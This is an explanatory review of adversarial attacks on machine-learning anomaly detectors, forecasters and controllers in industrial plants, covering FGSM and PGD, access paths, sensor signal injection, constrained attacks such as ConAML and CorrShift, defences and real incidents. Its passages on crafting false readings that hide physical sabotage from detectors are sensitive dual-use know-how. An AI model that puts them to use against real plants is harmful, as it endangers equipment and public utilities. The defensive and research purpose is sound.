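# Adversarial attacks on machine-learning models in IoT control and monitoring systems

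## Machine learning in control and monitoring, and what an adversarial perturbation is

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a deliberate change to the data the model uses, chosen to make its output wrong. Much of the research concerns images. For instance, black and white stickers on a road sign can make a vision model misread the sign. Models that use sensor data have the same weakness, and many are now used in industrial control systems, the computers and instruments that run waterworks, power grids and factories. A wrong output there can lead to damaged equipment. When a plant connects its sensors and machines to wider networks for data collection and analysis, it becomes part of the Internet of Things (IoT). *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 101 studies, lists anomaly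 detection, predictive maintenance and autonomous control among the uses of machine learning in industrial control.

Adversarial inputs predate deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces them to 2004 work on linear spam filters, with a forerunner in 1988. In 2013, two groups independently found that gradient optimization, the family of methods used to train neural networks, can also find inputs that defeat them.

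### From the sensor to the actuator

SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a scaled-down but working treatment plant in Singapore. In its first stage, a sensor called LIT101 measures the water level in a tank. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a log in which the level rises from 523.867 to 524.103 millimetres in one second as the tank fills.

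The reading travels over a local network to a programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that controls this stage. The PLC runs its control program on the reading and sends commands to the actuators, which here are a motorized valve on the inflow pipe and a pump that moves water out. For example, if the level is at or below 500 millimetres, the valve should be open twelve seconds later. The PLC also sends its data to SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the layer where operators watch the plant, change settings and issue their own commands. A database called the historian stores the data, with one row per second in this log.

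Anomaly detectors usually take plant data from SCADA and raise an alarm when the data depart from learned normal behaviour. Many papers call them intrusion detection systems. The detector that Jia and colleagues rebuilt for SWaT uses a recurrent neural network, a type of network for sequences, to predict the plant's next state from a window of past rows. A running total (CUSUM, for cumulative sum) then adds up the gaps between prediction and measurement, so a small gap can trigger the alarm if it persists. Other detectors compress the data, try to reconstruct them, and treat a large reconstruction error as a sign of an anomaly. Still others are classifiers that learn from labelled examples of attacks, although labelled attacks are often scarce, as Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues (2026) point out in *FEVA-ICS*, a benchmark of fourteen such detectors.

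A forecaster outputs a number about the future, such as tomorrow's electricity demand or the remaining useful life of a machine, which is the predicted operating time before it fails. Predictive maintenance rests on forecasts like that. The forecaster commands no actuator itself. Its errors reach the plant through whoever, or whatever, acts on the number: a maintenance crew that stays at home, or a scheduling program that starts too few generators. (The SWaT detector has a forecaster inside it, so the line between the two is not sharp.)

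A learned controller is the closest to the machinery because it does part of the PLC's job. It takes in readings and outputs a command or a set point, the target value for a pump or valve. Developers often train such controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to collect more reward. The controller's action changes the plant, which changes the next readings. Because of this closed loop, one wrong action can affect everything the controller does afterwards.

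### The definition, and three ways to measure size

A trained model f has parameters θ and takes an input x. For a plant model, x is a list of n numbers, typically the recent readings of many signals; four consecutive rows of 51 signals give n = 204. An adversarial perturbation is a list δ of the same length that an attacker adds to x to make the output f(x + δ) wrong. The perturbation must belong to a set S of permitted changes.

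Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the attacker's task as a maximization. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how far the model's output for x lies from the correct answer y, and the attacker looks for

max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ in S.

Ghosh and colleagues turn this round and look for the smallest δ that flips the detector's verdict.

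An attack can be untargeted, where any wrong output will do, or targeted, where the attacker wants one particular wrong output. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat targeted attacks as the stronger kind. The distinction disappears for a detector with only the labels "normal" and "attack", since each input has just one wrong label. It still applies to forecasting models, where an attacker may be content with any bad forecast or may want a specific one, such as a remaining life of 200 days for a bearing that is about to fail.

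The set S needs a measure of size. Carlini and Wagner define the three in common use:

- The L0 norm counts the entries of δ that differ from zero.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary length of δ: square every entry, add the squares, take the root.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest single entry, ignoring its sign.

Image research uses these norms to approximate what a human eye would notice, though Carlini and Wagner concede that none of them does so perfectly. For plant data, L0 is instead roughly the number of readings the attacker has to falsify (one sensor over four seconds counts as four entries), and L-infinity is the largest difference between any one reading and its true value.

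Units matter too. A change of 5 is trivial for a level in millimetres and enormous for a pH value, so Ghosh and colleagues give each signal j its own limit, in proportion to the range of its recorded values:

εⱼ = α · (maxⱼ − minⱼ).

With α = 0.02, an attacker may change the reading of a level sensor with a range of 0 to 1,000 millimetres by up to 20 millimetres. Limiting the norm of the perturbation does not ensure that the false level is physically plausible, which also requires it to agree with the inflow.

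### Fifty sensors, two per cent each

Suppose a detector computes its score as a weighted sum of 50 sensor readings, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and a score above some threshold raises the alarm. An attacker may change each reading by at most 0.02. To reduce the score the most, the attacker lowers every reading with a positive weight and raises every reading with a negative one. Each change reduces the score by 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, so all 50 together reduce it by 0.1.

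If the changes stay the same size but their signs are picked at random, most of them cancel. The resulting shift in the score has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.002 × √50, or about 0.014, which is one seventh of the attacker's shift. If the true score were 0.05 above the threshold, the attacker would bring it to 0.05 below, while random signs would bring it below the threshold about once in 6,500 tries.

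In this example the attacker's δ has an L-infinity norm of 0.02, an L2 norm of about 0.14 and an L0 norm of 50. To shift the score by the same 0.1 through a single sensor, the attacker would have to change that sensor's reading by its entire range, which would lower the L0 norm to 1 and raise both the L2 and L-infinity norms to 1. Calling a perturbation "small" is therefore meaningless without specifying the norm. An attacker with access to one cable faces different limits from one with access to the whole data stream, and testing a model under one set of limits does not show how it would perform under the other.

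The arithmetic comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). For n inputs, a limit ε on the change to each and an average weight of size m, the worst-case shift is ε·m·n. This grows in proportion to n, whereas the random shift grows only with the square root of n. More sensors and longer time windows therefore let an attacker cause a larger shift, provided the weights do not shrink as inputs are added. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this is also the main cause of the weakness in neural networks, because designers build them to behave almost linearly so that they train easily. This remains a hypothesis, and Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible explanation, at least for images, that models rely on fragile features that do not match human perception.

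### The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent

A neural network has no single list of weights from which to read off the worst direction. It does have a gradient. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL, gives for each reading the rate at which the loss rises as that reading rises. Near x the network behaves approximately like a linear model with the gradient as its weights, and the worst small change is then the one from the example: move every reading by the full ε, in the direction of its gradient's sign. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

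x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

One backward pass through the network, the same computation used at every training step, gives all the signs. For a linear classifier such as logistic regression, FGSM finds the worst perturbation possible within the limit ε. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this with a classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε = 0.25, on pixels between 0 and 1, FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. People can still read a digit after such a change, but a water-level reading that is off by a quarter of the sensor's range is not a subtle error, so image tests give little indication of how small a change would suffice in a plant.

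For a curved loss surface a single step is crude, because the gradient at x may point the wrong way a short distance off. Carlini and Wagner stress that the inventors designed FGSM for speed and did not intend it to find the smallest successful change. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

Here xᵗ is the input after t steps, and α is now the length of a step. Π is projection, which moves any point outside the permitted set to the nearest point inside it. With an L-infinity limit, projection is just clipping, which sets any reading that has moved more than ε from its true value back to exactly ε away. Although PGD stands for projected gradient descent, the attack increases the loss. FGSM is PGD with a single step of length ε.

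Because PGD can get stuck on a local peak, Mądry and colleagues start it from many random points inside the permitted set. For each of several test images, they ran 100,000 starts and found that the final losses lay close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no attack that relies on gradients alone will do much better than PGD, though they allow that isolated higher peaks may exist. Their evidence comes from only two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Still, the result explains why PGD became a standard test. Withstanding FGSM is weak evidence of robustness because FGSM produces only one estimate of the worst case.

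The best-known defence, adversarial training, uses the same mathematics. The developer runs the attack during training and teaches the model the right answers on the altered inputs. Mądry and colleagues describe this as minimizing over θ the loss that the attacker maximizes over δ. Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training to cut a digit classifier's error rate on FGSM inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%. Against stronger attacks, the best adversarially trained models of Mądry and colleagues were 89% accurate on digits but only 46% accurate on photographs. The method also takes a lot of computation, and Vassilev and colleagues note that the model usually loses some accuracy on unaltered data.

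### Noise, drift, faults and false data injection

Sensors give wrong values even without an attacker. This measurement noise is like the random-sign case of the example. It doesn't depend on the model's weights, and most of its effect cancels. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on random noise gave their digit classifier little protection against adversarial perturbations. As a control, they trained it on images with random changes of up to the same size ε, and its error rate on FGSM inputs stayed between 86% and 90%, about the same as with no protection.

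Drift is a slow error in one direction, for instance from an ageing or dirty instrument. In the fifty-sensor detector, a drift of 0.02 in one sensor moves the score by 0.002. Several sensors may drift together if they share a cause such as temperature, but their directions would match the signs of the weights only by accident. A sensor fault, such as a reading stuck at its maximum, can shift the score by as much as 0.1, the same amount as the attack, but the error is large and in one place, where an engineer can look for it.

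False data injection replaces true readings with false ones, and it does not have to target a machine-learning model. In an example that Jia and colleagues give from SWaT, an attacker makes the reported tank level rise by 1 millimetre per second. The control logic responds to water that is not there, and the tank runs low enough to damage the pump. An adversarial perturbation delivered through sensor readings is also false data injection, but the attacker computes it against a particular model.

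An attacker can combine spoofing with an adversarial perturbation. In the attacks that Jia and colleagues study, spoofing does the physical harm, and an added perturbation makes the detector report normal operation. A perturbation can also set off false alarms when the plant is healthy. In both cases the attacker has to be careful, because the control logic may also act on the altered values. Too much added noise, or a change to the wrong actuator value, alters the physical process as well as the detector's output. Attackers of image classifiers don't have this problem, because the label has no effect on the photograph.

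### When the attack happens, and what the attacker knows

FGSM and PGD are used for evasion, in which an attacker manipulates the inputs to a trained model while it is in use. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, at first training or at a later retraining, and the resulting error remains when the model is put into use. In a backdoor attack, which is a form of poisoning, the model behaves normally until a pattern chosen by the attacker appears in its input. Vassilev and colleagues observe that a backdoor attack is the only attack in the literature that requires control of both the training data and the data the model receives in use.

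Model extraction copies a model without corrupting its output. The attacker sends the model many inputs, records the outputs and infers its parameters or decision boundary. For a plant operator, the main danger is that the attacker can then use a good copy to practice an evasion attack.

The usefulness of such a copy depends on what the attacker already knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker knows at most the inputs and outputs, and an anomaly detector's output may only show whether an alarm went off. Vassilev and colleagues call everything in between gray-box, such as when an attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters.

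A black-box attacker can probe the model repeatedly with altered inputs and keep the changes that help. Alternatively, the attacker can train a surrogate model to imitate the target and use FGSM or PGD to compute a perturbation on the surrogate. This attack relies on transfer, which occurs when a perturbation made for one model also works on another. Ghosh and colleagues use the surrogate method, trying up to three networks in order of increasing complexity and stopping at the first whose outputs match the target detector's more than 95% of the time.

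An attacker can also face both conditions at once. In the experiments of Jia and colleagues, the attacker knows the neural network fully but learns only whether the separate rule checkers in the PLCs accept the data. Vassilev and colleagues justify white-box tests as a measure of the worst case. A high success rate in such a test shows that damaging inputs exist, but not how many real intruders could find them.

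### The water datasets

Three water datasets recur throughout this research. The first is a recording from SWaT. According to the *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* page of the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD), it covers 11 days of continuous operation, 7 of them normal and 4 with a total of 41 attacks, and includes network traffic and the values of 51 sensors and actuators. Ghosh and colleagues report that about 12% of the data is attack data. But they count 449,920 rows, less than half of what 11 days at one row per second would produce, so the 12% seems to describe only the part of the recording that contains the attacks. Over all 11 days, the share would be nearer 6%.

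WADI (Water Distribution) is a second physical testbed that models the supply of water to consumers. SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* page lists data from 123 sensors and actuators over 16 days, with 14 days of normal operation followed by 2 days containing 15 attacks. Attack data can therefore make up at most an eighth of the dataset. In December 2019 the university removed readings from periods when the plant was unstable, so results on the older and newer versions are not strictly comparable.

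BATADAL is a simulated dataset from the competition described in *Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms* (Taormina, Galelli and colleagues, 2018), which used C-Town, a medium-sized distribution network. One file covers a year without attacks. A second covers about six months with several attacks, though some of the labels are approximate, according to SUTD's *BATtle of Attack Detection Algorithms (BATADAL)* page. WaterFutures, which distributes the data as a benchmark, counts 43 columns of readings plus the attack label. Ghosh and colleagues find attacks in 435 of 4,178 rows, about 10%. That row total works out to roughly one row per hour, compared with one per second in SWaT.

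Plain accuracy is a poor measure of a detector when so few rows record attacks. On the SWaT rows that Ghosh and colleagues count, a program that never raised an alarm would be right 88% of the time.

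## How an attacker reaches the model's inputs, and why small changes are used

FGSM and PGD assume that the attacker can add δ to the model's input x. In a plant, x is a set of readings that pass through several devices before reaching the model, so the attacker must control at least one of those devices or a link between them. A threat model specifies which signals the attacker can read, which they can change, and what they know about the model.

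An attacker may be able to read signals without being able to change them, or the reverse. Someone who steals a copy of the historian can read every signal but can't change any. Someone with a radio transmitter behind a wall may be able to push one temperature reading up or down without seeing any data. Neither could carry out the fifty-sensor attack from the earlier example.

Being able to read a system's data helps an attacker learn about its model, because a surrogate model needs training data similar to the target's. Sánchez Collado (2026) points out in *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* that studies of surrogate attacks on power grids tend to assume the attacker has such data. Of the 34 grid studies that thesis reviews, 20 included a white-box attacker. An attacker can also learn about a model from software that explains its output by ranking the signals that influenced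 it most. In one of the 34 studies, the attacker used such a ranking to choose two features of an intrusion detector's input and altered only those.

Attackers face a further difficulty when a detector takes features, such as statistics computed from network traffic, rather than raw readings. An attacker may find a change to the features that fools the detector but have no way to produce real traffic with those features. Sánchez Collado calls this the inverse feature mapping problem. Experiments that only edit rows of a stored dataset don't address this problem.

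### Links, gateways and brokers

*False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things and Deep Learning* (Mode, Calyam and Hoque, 2019) describes the path of data from a jet engine. Sensors send readings by radio to the engine's central control. The aircraft stores the readings and sends them in batches to a ground station, where a program predicts the engine's remaining useful life from a database. An attacker can insert false data at the sensors, on the links or in the programs that process the readings. Mode and colleagues consider it tedious to tamper with the physical sensors and easier to target the links and programs.

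The point of entry also determines what a false value can affect. In SWaT, a false tank level inserted between the sensor and the PLC changes what the pump does, while the same value inserted between SCADA and the anomaly detector changes only the detector's output.

Many industrial links are poorly protected against an intruder who is already on the network. Modbus, a 1979 protocol for serial cables, now also runs over ordinary networks as Modbus TCP, and Sánchez Collado notes that it has no built-in authentication or encryption. A device that receives a Modbus message has no built-in way to check whether someone changed it on the way. Modbus accounted for 57% of attacks on industrial protocols in 2025, according to figures from the security company Forescout in TechTarget's *News brief*. Newer electrical substations send digitized current and voltage measurements over the network instead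 of copper wiring, so an intruder on that network can reach measurements that once required access to the wires.

A gateway collects readings from many devices and forwards them. A message broker is software that passes each reading to every program that subscribes to it. An attacker who takes over either one can read and change many signals at once, which comes closest to the broad access that many experiments assume. The attacker may not need to get near the machinery. TechTarget also cites the security company TXOne Networks, which traced 96% of industrial incidents in 2025 to compromised office IT systems. Kim and colleagues place monitoring and data analytics in the upper levels of a plant's network, above the controllers, so an intruder coming from the office side may well reach the models before the controllers.

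### Physical interference with a sensor

An attacker can also make a sensor give a false reading without breaking into any digital system. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2019) surveys attacks that use sound, light or radio waves to change a reading while the quantity being measured stays the same. Holding a flame to a thermometer does not count, because the thermometer then correctly measures a real temperature.

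Radio interference can work through a flaw in amplifiers. An ideal amplifier multiplies its input voltage v by a constant. A real one adds a small term in the square of v:

output = a₁v + a₂v².

If the wiring picks up a fast oscillation, v = V cos ωt, the squared term produces a constant, a₂V²/2, plus another fast oscillation, because cos² ωt = ½ + ½ cos 2ωt. A filter further along removes the oscillations but lets the constant through, since a steady offset looks like a slightly different temperature. Engineers call this effect rectification.

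In *Trick or Heat?* (2019), Tu, Rodriguez and colleagues used rectification to attack an infant incubator. Without touching the device or setting off its temperature alarms, they made its control system heat the cabin to 38.5°C or cool it to 29°C, both dangerous for a newborn.

Sound can act on the moving structures inside miniature gyroscopes and accelerometers, which resonate at certain frequencies. *Injected and Delivered* (2018) describes acoustic attacks that use this resonance to deceive control systems. Converting the signal to digital values adds another weakness. A converter that samples 100 times a second records a vibration of 101 cycles per second as a slow swing of one cycle per second, which is well within the range of believable readings.

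Power equipment has similar weaknesses. In simulations reported in *ReThink* (2024), a constant false signal on one phase of a power inverter's voltage sensor made the inverter's output oscillate when its protection did not trip. In *PowerRadio*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2024) sent interference through the ground wiring that a building's sockets share. The interference got past voltage regulators and put stripes in a security camera's image, and the detection software then missed an intruder. They trace the weakness to missing shielding between ground and signal wires and to circuit asymmetries, both of which designers can address.

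A sensor may also arrive already compromised. In *SenTrojan*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added or altered a few analog components in 14 sensors so that a particular physical signal would switch on a hidden fault. The triggers worked more than 95% of the time on average. Until triggered, the sensors behaved almost normally, and some designs responded only to triggers that lasted longer than a typical factory test. An attacker would need an accomplice in the sensor's design, manufacture or maintenance.

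The main limit of all these methods for producing adversarial perturbations is precision. They typically produce an offset, an oscillation or a burst of pulses on a particular sensor, whereas FGSM requires a chosen change to every reading the attacker controls. How well they work outside a laboratory is also unclear. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen wrote in 2019 that nobody had openly carried out such an attack outside one, and *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites later doubts about their practicality. In most studies, the attacker can examine an identical device beforehand and gets some feedback during the attack, such as a change in an indicator light.

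### What message authentication can and cannot stop

The usual protection for data on a network is a message authentication code, a short tag that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver computes the tag again and rejects the message if the two tags differ. If the sensor tags its readings and the program that feeds the model checks the tags, neither an intruder on the network nor a compromised broker can alter a reading unnoticed. The tagged message also needs to include a counter or time stamp, or an attacker can resend old genuine readings.

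This protection covers a reading only between the device that adds the tag and the device that checks it. Many old sensors cannot compute tags. If a gateway does it for them, an attacker who controls the gateway can put valid tags on false values. A tag also doesn't hide the reading, so an eavesdropper can still collect data for a surrogate model unless the plant encrypts its traffic.

Authentication does not protect against physical interference or a tampered sensor, because the reading is already false when the authentication tag is added. As Giechaskiel and Rasmussen write, "there is no way to authenticate the measurement itself".

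They do describe a partial substitute, proposed by Zhang and Rasmussen. During each measurement, the circuit switches the sensor off and on in a secret sequence of n bits. While the sensor is off, the recorded signal should be close to zero, so any interference from an attacker shows up in it. To avoid detection, the attacker has to guess all n bits correctly, which has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 10, that is one chance in 1,024 for a single measurement and less than one in a million for two in a row. Each measurement requires 2n samples.

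Simpler defences keep the interference out. In one experiment that Giechaskiel and Rasmussen review, shielding with large gaps in it still weakened the injected signal by 40 decibels, to a hundredth of its amplitude. Since the offset from rectification is proportional to the square of the amplitude, the same shielding would cut the offset to a ten-thousandth. Tu and colleagues propose a detector that measures interference at the frequencies where the sensor is vulnerable, so that software can estimate how reliable the reading is. Combining sensors of different types also makes attacks harder, though researchers have defeated at least one standard method of combining them. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen judged most of the evidence for such countermeasures to be theoretical.

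### The objection that perturbations are unnecessary

If an attacker can already falsify sensor readings, it is fair to ask why they would bother with a machine-learning model. The objection can be set out in three premises:

1. To perturb the inputs of a plant's model, an attacker must control sensor readings.
2. An attacker who controls sensor readings can already do serious harm with ordinary false data.
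3. An attacker who can already do serious harm gains nothing from a perturbation computed against a model.

If all three are true, adversarial perturbations add nothing to the danger. Mode and colleagues consider a version of this objection for aircraft, asking why someone with access to the sensors would tamper with a maintenance forecast when they could attack the navigation or landing systems. They answer that a direct attack is more likely to be detected than false readings within a sensor's normal range. This is plausible, but they don't measure how likely either is to be detected.

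Premise 2 is often true. Neither the incubator attack nor the false tank level in SWaT that could run a pump dry required a learned model. If only ordinary control logic connects the reading to the damage, the objection is correct.

Premise 1 conflates access to the model's inputs with access to the PLC's inputs. An attacker who has broken into the historian or the analytics server may control the readings that the model receives but not those that the PLC receives. In that case, they cannot run the pump dry by falsifying the level reading. They can silence a detector or delay a repair, but only by making the model produce a wrong output.

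Premise 3 depends on what the attacker has to get past. A limit alarm goes off when a single signal leaves a fixed range. An attacker can avoid it without using gradients, just by keeping each false value inside the range, which Mode and colleagues note is often printed in the sensor's data sheet. An anomaly detector is harder to avoid because it compares many signals with each other and with their recent past.

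Even then, an attacker who controls every signal going to the detector can replay a recording of normal operation. Partial access makes replay less reliable, since the recorded values may contradict the true readings next to them. (The section on hiding attacks from anomaly detectors gives the measurements.) This is where a computed perturbation has something to offer. In the fifty-sensor example, the score was 0.05 above the alarm threshold and each weight was +0.1 or −0.1. An attacker who controls k sensors and knows the signs of their weights can bring the score down to the threshold by moving each reading by 0.5/k:

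| Sensors the attacker controls | Change needed in each, as a share of its range |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 1 | 50% |

If the attacker didn't know the signs, most of the changes would cancel out, like the random ones in that example. Knowledge of the model makes small changes to a few sensors effective. The table also shows that limited access is an obstacle, because an attacker who controls fewer sensors has to make larger, more visible changes.

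Attackers also have reason to keep changes small because operators may notice large ones. Someone watching a trend line would probably notice a tank level jump by half its range but might well miss a shift of 1%. Experiments with experienced operators would be needed to measure how much they miss.

Small perturbations are useful only to an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed, for example to keep causing damage for weeks or to make it pass for ordinary wear. An attacker who wants to wreck a machine once and doesn't mind being discovered has no need for them, and neither does one with full access. They make sense when the attacker has only partial access, needs secrecy and has to get past a learned model.

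### The record of real attacks

Stuxnet is the best-known case of an attack that deceived a monitoring system. According to TechTarget, the malware was in use by 2009, came to light in 2010, and destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. While it drove the centrifuges outside their normal operating conditions, it replayed earlier, normal readings to the monitoring system. This was a false data injection attack that did not involve a machine-learning model.

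An older sabotage program, fast16, came closer to attacking a model. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that fast16's core components date from 2005 and that it corrupted the results of engineering simulations without giving the engineers any sign of a problem. But it did this by interfering with the software's calculations, not by supplying misleading inputs.

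Recent attackers have mostly used simpler means. In a campaign against US infrastructure that began by March 2026, Iran-linked hackers reached PLCs directly over the internet and worked on them with the manufacturer's own engineering software, as Jacobs reports in *Iran-linked hackers are now targeting industrial controllers in US infrastructure*. They altered project files and the values on operators' displays. According to Automation World's *Iran-Linked Hackers Target U.S. Industrial Control Systems*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA advised plants to take PLCs off the open internet and to set the physical mode switch to "run" on the affected Rockwell models. Later research by the security group Unit 42, summarized in ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026), describes hackers rewriting control logic and faking operators' readings. An anomaly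 detector that takes its data from the same source as those displays could receive the same false values.

Attackers have also targeted refrigeration. Help Net Security reports that an intruder at an Israeli food producer forced valves open, which flooded the compressors with liquid carbon dioxide and destroyed them. Bosch's *French Supermarket Cyberattack Exposes Potential Risks for U.S. Grocers* (October 2026) reported an attack that disrupted refrigeration at about 700 supermarkets.

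In recent incident reports, AI appears as the attacker's tool rather than the target. *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors* (Kovacs, 2026) covers a joint warning from US agencies about one such campaign. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 espionage operation in which attackers used the language model Claude against about 30 organizations.

None of these accounts contains a confirmed attack on a plant's machine-learning model. Two likely reasons are that attackers have had easier options, with thousands of PLCs exposed to the internet, and that they lack expertise. Help Net Security, drawing on a review of roughly forty incidents by the security company Kaspersky, argues that few intruders understand the machinery well enough to break it. ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, destroyed itself because of an error in its targeting check. Attackers who struggle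 with these tasks are unlikely to attempt attacks that require computing a model's gradients.

The absence of known cases is weak evidence that such attacks would fail. A successful evasion triggers no alarm, and *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025) notes that physical interference with sensors often looks like a disturbance in the environment. If a pump breaks and the detector raised no alarm, an investigator might reasonably conclude that the pump failed on its own.

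## What makes a false reading physically plausible

Sensor readings in a plant depend on one another, so an attacker cannot plausibly change one without regard to the others, as they could with a pixel in a photograph. Where one wire splits into two, for instance, the current in the first must equal the sum of the currents in the other two. An attacker who raises only the first reading may fool a neural network, but a program that adds up the currents will reject the data. *ConAML* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) takes this example from power grids, where software already discards readings that fail such checks.

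A physical invariant is a relation that the process must obey. Each sensor also has a limited range, a tank can only fill so fast, and the control logic makes some readings rise and fall together. FGSM and PGD do not enforce any of these constraints unless the attacker adds them.

### The attacker's problem as constrained optimization

Ghosh and colleagues define the task as finding the smallest perturbation δ that meets four conditions. X is a series of rows x₁, x₂ and so on, and δₜ is the change to row t. The detector's output, f(X + δ), is 1 for "attack" and 0 for "normal", and y is the true label.

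minimize ‖δ‖ₚ, subject to

1. f(X + δ) = 0 if y = 1, or f(X + δ) = 1 if y = 0
2. xₜ + δₜ ∈ P(xₜ), for every t
3. ‖δₜ₊₁ − δₜ‖₂ < 2τ, for every t
4. δₜ is the same in every time window that contains row t

Condition 1 says that the detector must be wrong. It covers both hiding an attack and raising a false alarm.

In condition 2, P(xₜ) is the set of physically valid values at time t. Ghosh and colleagues enforce this condition by clipping each false reading to the sensor's operating range. They also reset valve and pump values to states the devices can take, since a valve that can only be open or shut cannot be 0.3 open.

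Condition 3 uses τ to limit how fast the perturbation may change. Without it, a thermometer reading could jump from 10 to 50 degrees in one step, which would probably trigger a safety mechanism. The attack keeps each sensor's perturbation between −ε and +ε, with ε smaller than τ, so the perturbation always changes by less than 2τ in a step. This isn't quite enough for many sensors together, because if the perturbations on 51 sensors all change by 2ε at once, the L2 norm of the combined change is about seven times 2ε.

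Condition 4 comes from the detector's software. A detector that reads the data in windows of four rows, moving forward one row at a time, uses almost every row in four windows. The attacker can give each reading only one false value, but the gradient may point toward a higher value in one window and a lower value in the next. Ghosh and colleagues consider this one reason FGSM and PGD are less effective on plant data.

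None of the four conditions contains an explicit physical law. P(xₜ) could in principle include such laws, but Ghosh and colleagues judged the plant too complex to model. Their attack, CorrShift, uses correlations between sensors instead. It shifts strongly correlated sensors in the same direction and anti-correlated ones in opposite directions, and it holds each shift constant over a batch of rows, such as two minutes of data. CorrShift beat FGSM and PGD on most of the group's detectors.

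### A tank whose readings have to add up

Consider a tank with a floor area A of 2 square metres. Water flows in at 1.0 litre per second and out at 0.4. In one minute the tank gains 36 litres, and the level rises by 18 millimetres. The readings obey a mass balance:

A · (h₂ − h₁) = (q_in − q_out) · Δt,

where h₁ and h₂ are the levels at the start and end of the interval Δt, and q_in and q_out are the flows.

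Suppose an attacker makes the level appear to rise by 30 millimetres instead. The value is within the sensor's range, and the rise isn't abrupt. But 30 millimetres in this tank is 60 litres, and the flow meters account for only 36. The 24-litre difference between the two sides of the equation is called the residual.

An attacker who also controls the inflow reading can raise it to 1.4 litres per second. The net inflow is then 1.0 litre per second, or 60 litres per minute, which makes the readings consistent. A change that repairs one relation often breaks another. For example, setting the outflow reading to zero would balance the flows equally well, but the outflow pump's status would still show it running.

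Subtracting the true balance from the false one gives the condition that the perturbation itself has to meet:

A · (δh₂ − δh₁) = (δ_in − δ_out) · Δt.

The balance check can detect only changes in the level error. It can catch a constant error of 12 millimetres in the step where the error begins, but after that the error can stay for hours without violating the balance.

The equation also shows how much a trusted sensor limits an attacker. Ten minutes of data, with one reading per minute, contain 11 levels, 10 inflows and 10 outflows. If the attacker controls all 31 numbers, the ten balance equations leave 21 of them free. If the attacker can't alter either flow meter's readings, the same ten equations constrain the 11 levels, and the attacker can only shift all the levels by the same amount. If the first level is also known to be true, the attacker can't change any level without violating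 the equations.

Real checks are less strict because meters are imperfect. An inflow meter that is off by 1% produces a residual of 0.6 litres per minute. If the check tolerates 2 litres per minute, an attacker can raise the level reading by 1 millimetre per minute, or 60 millimetres in an hour, without changing the flow readings. Adding up the residuals over the hour would reveal a discrepancy of 120 litres, though the meter's error alone would produce 36 litres.

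### Two attacks that respect the constraints

ConAML extends this reasoning to any set of linear relations. The attacker writes the relations among the readings they control, M, as a matrix equation, ΦM = c. The readings must still satisfy this equation after the attacker adds a perturbation Δ, so Φ(M + Δ) = c and therefore ΦΔ = 0. The sum of two perturbations that meet this condition also meets it, so the attacker can build up a large change from small steps.

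At each step, Li and colleagues take the gradient's values for some of the readings and calculate the rest from Φ. In the three-meter example, the two branch meters follow the gradient, and the first meter changes by the sum of their changes. This preserves the relation but ignores the gradient's value for the first meter, so a step can occasionally make the attack worse. For inequalities, such as a rule that one flow cannot exceed another, the attacker takes ordinary gradient steps until they reach a limit, then uses the equality method.

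The black-box attacker in this study has a surrogate model but cannot see or change the other sensors. The attacker substitutes many recorded values for the missing readings and looks for one perturbation that works with most of them.

Li and colleagues tested the method on a simulated power grid with 46 current readings and on SWaT, where the attacker controlled up to seven flow meters. The table measures the size of the false data by its L2 norm. A larger value is better for this attacker, who wants to distort the readings as much as possible without being detected.

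| Data | Readings controlled | Detected, ConAML black-box | Size, no constraints | Size, ConAML white-box | Size, ConAML black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 10 | 14.4% | 4,077 | 2,528 | 1,843 |
| Grid | 13 | 4.3% | 8,404 | 4,984 | 4,787 |
| Grid | 15 | 28.1% | 7,979 | 7,029 | 9,079 |
| SWaT | 2 | 1.3% | 3.24 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| SWaT | 5 | 2.3% | 2.85 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| SWaT | 7 | 1.1% | 4.31 | 1.05 | 0.41 |

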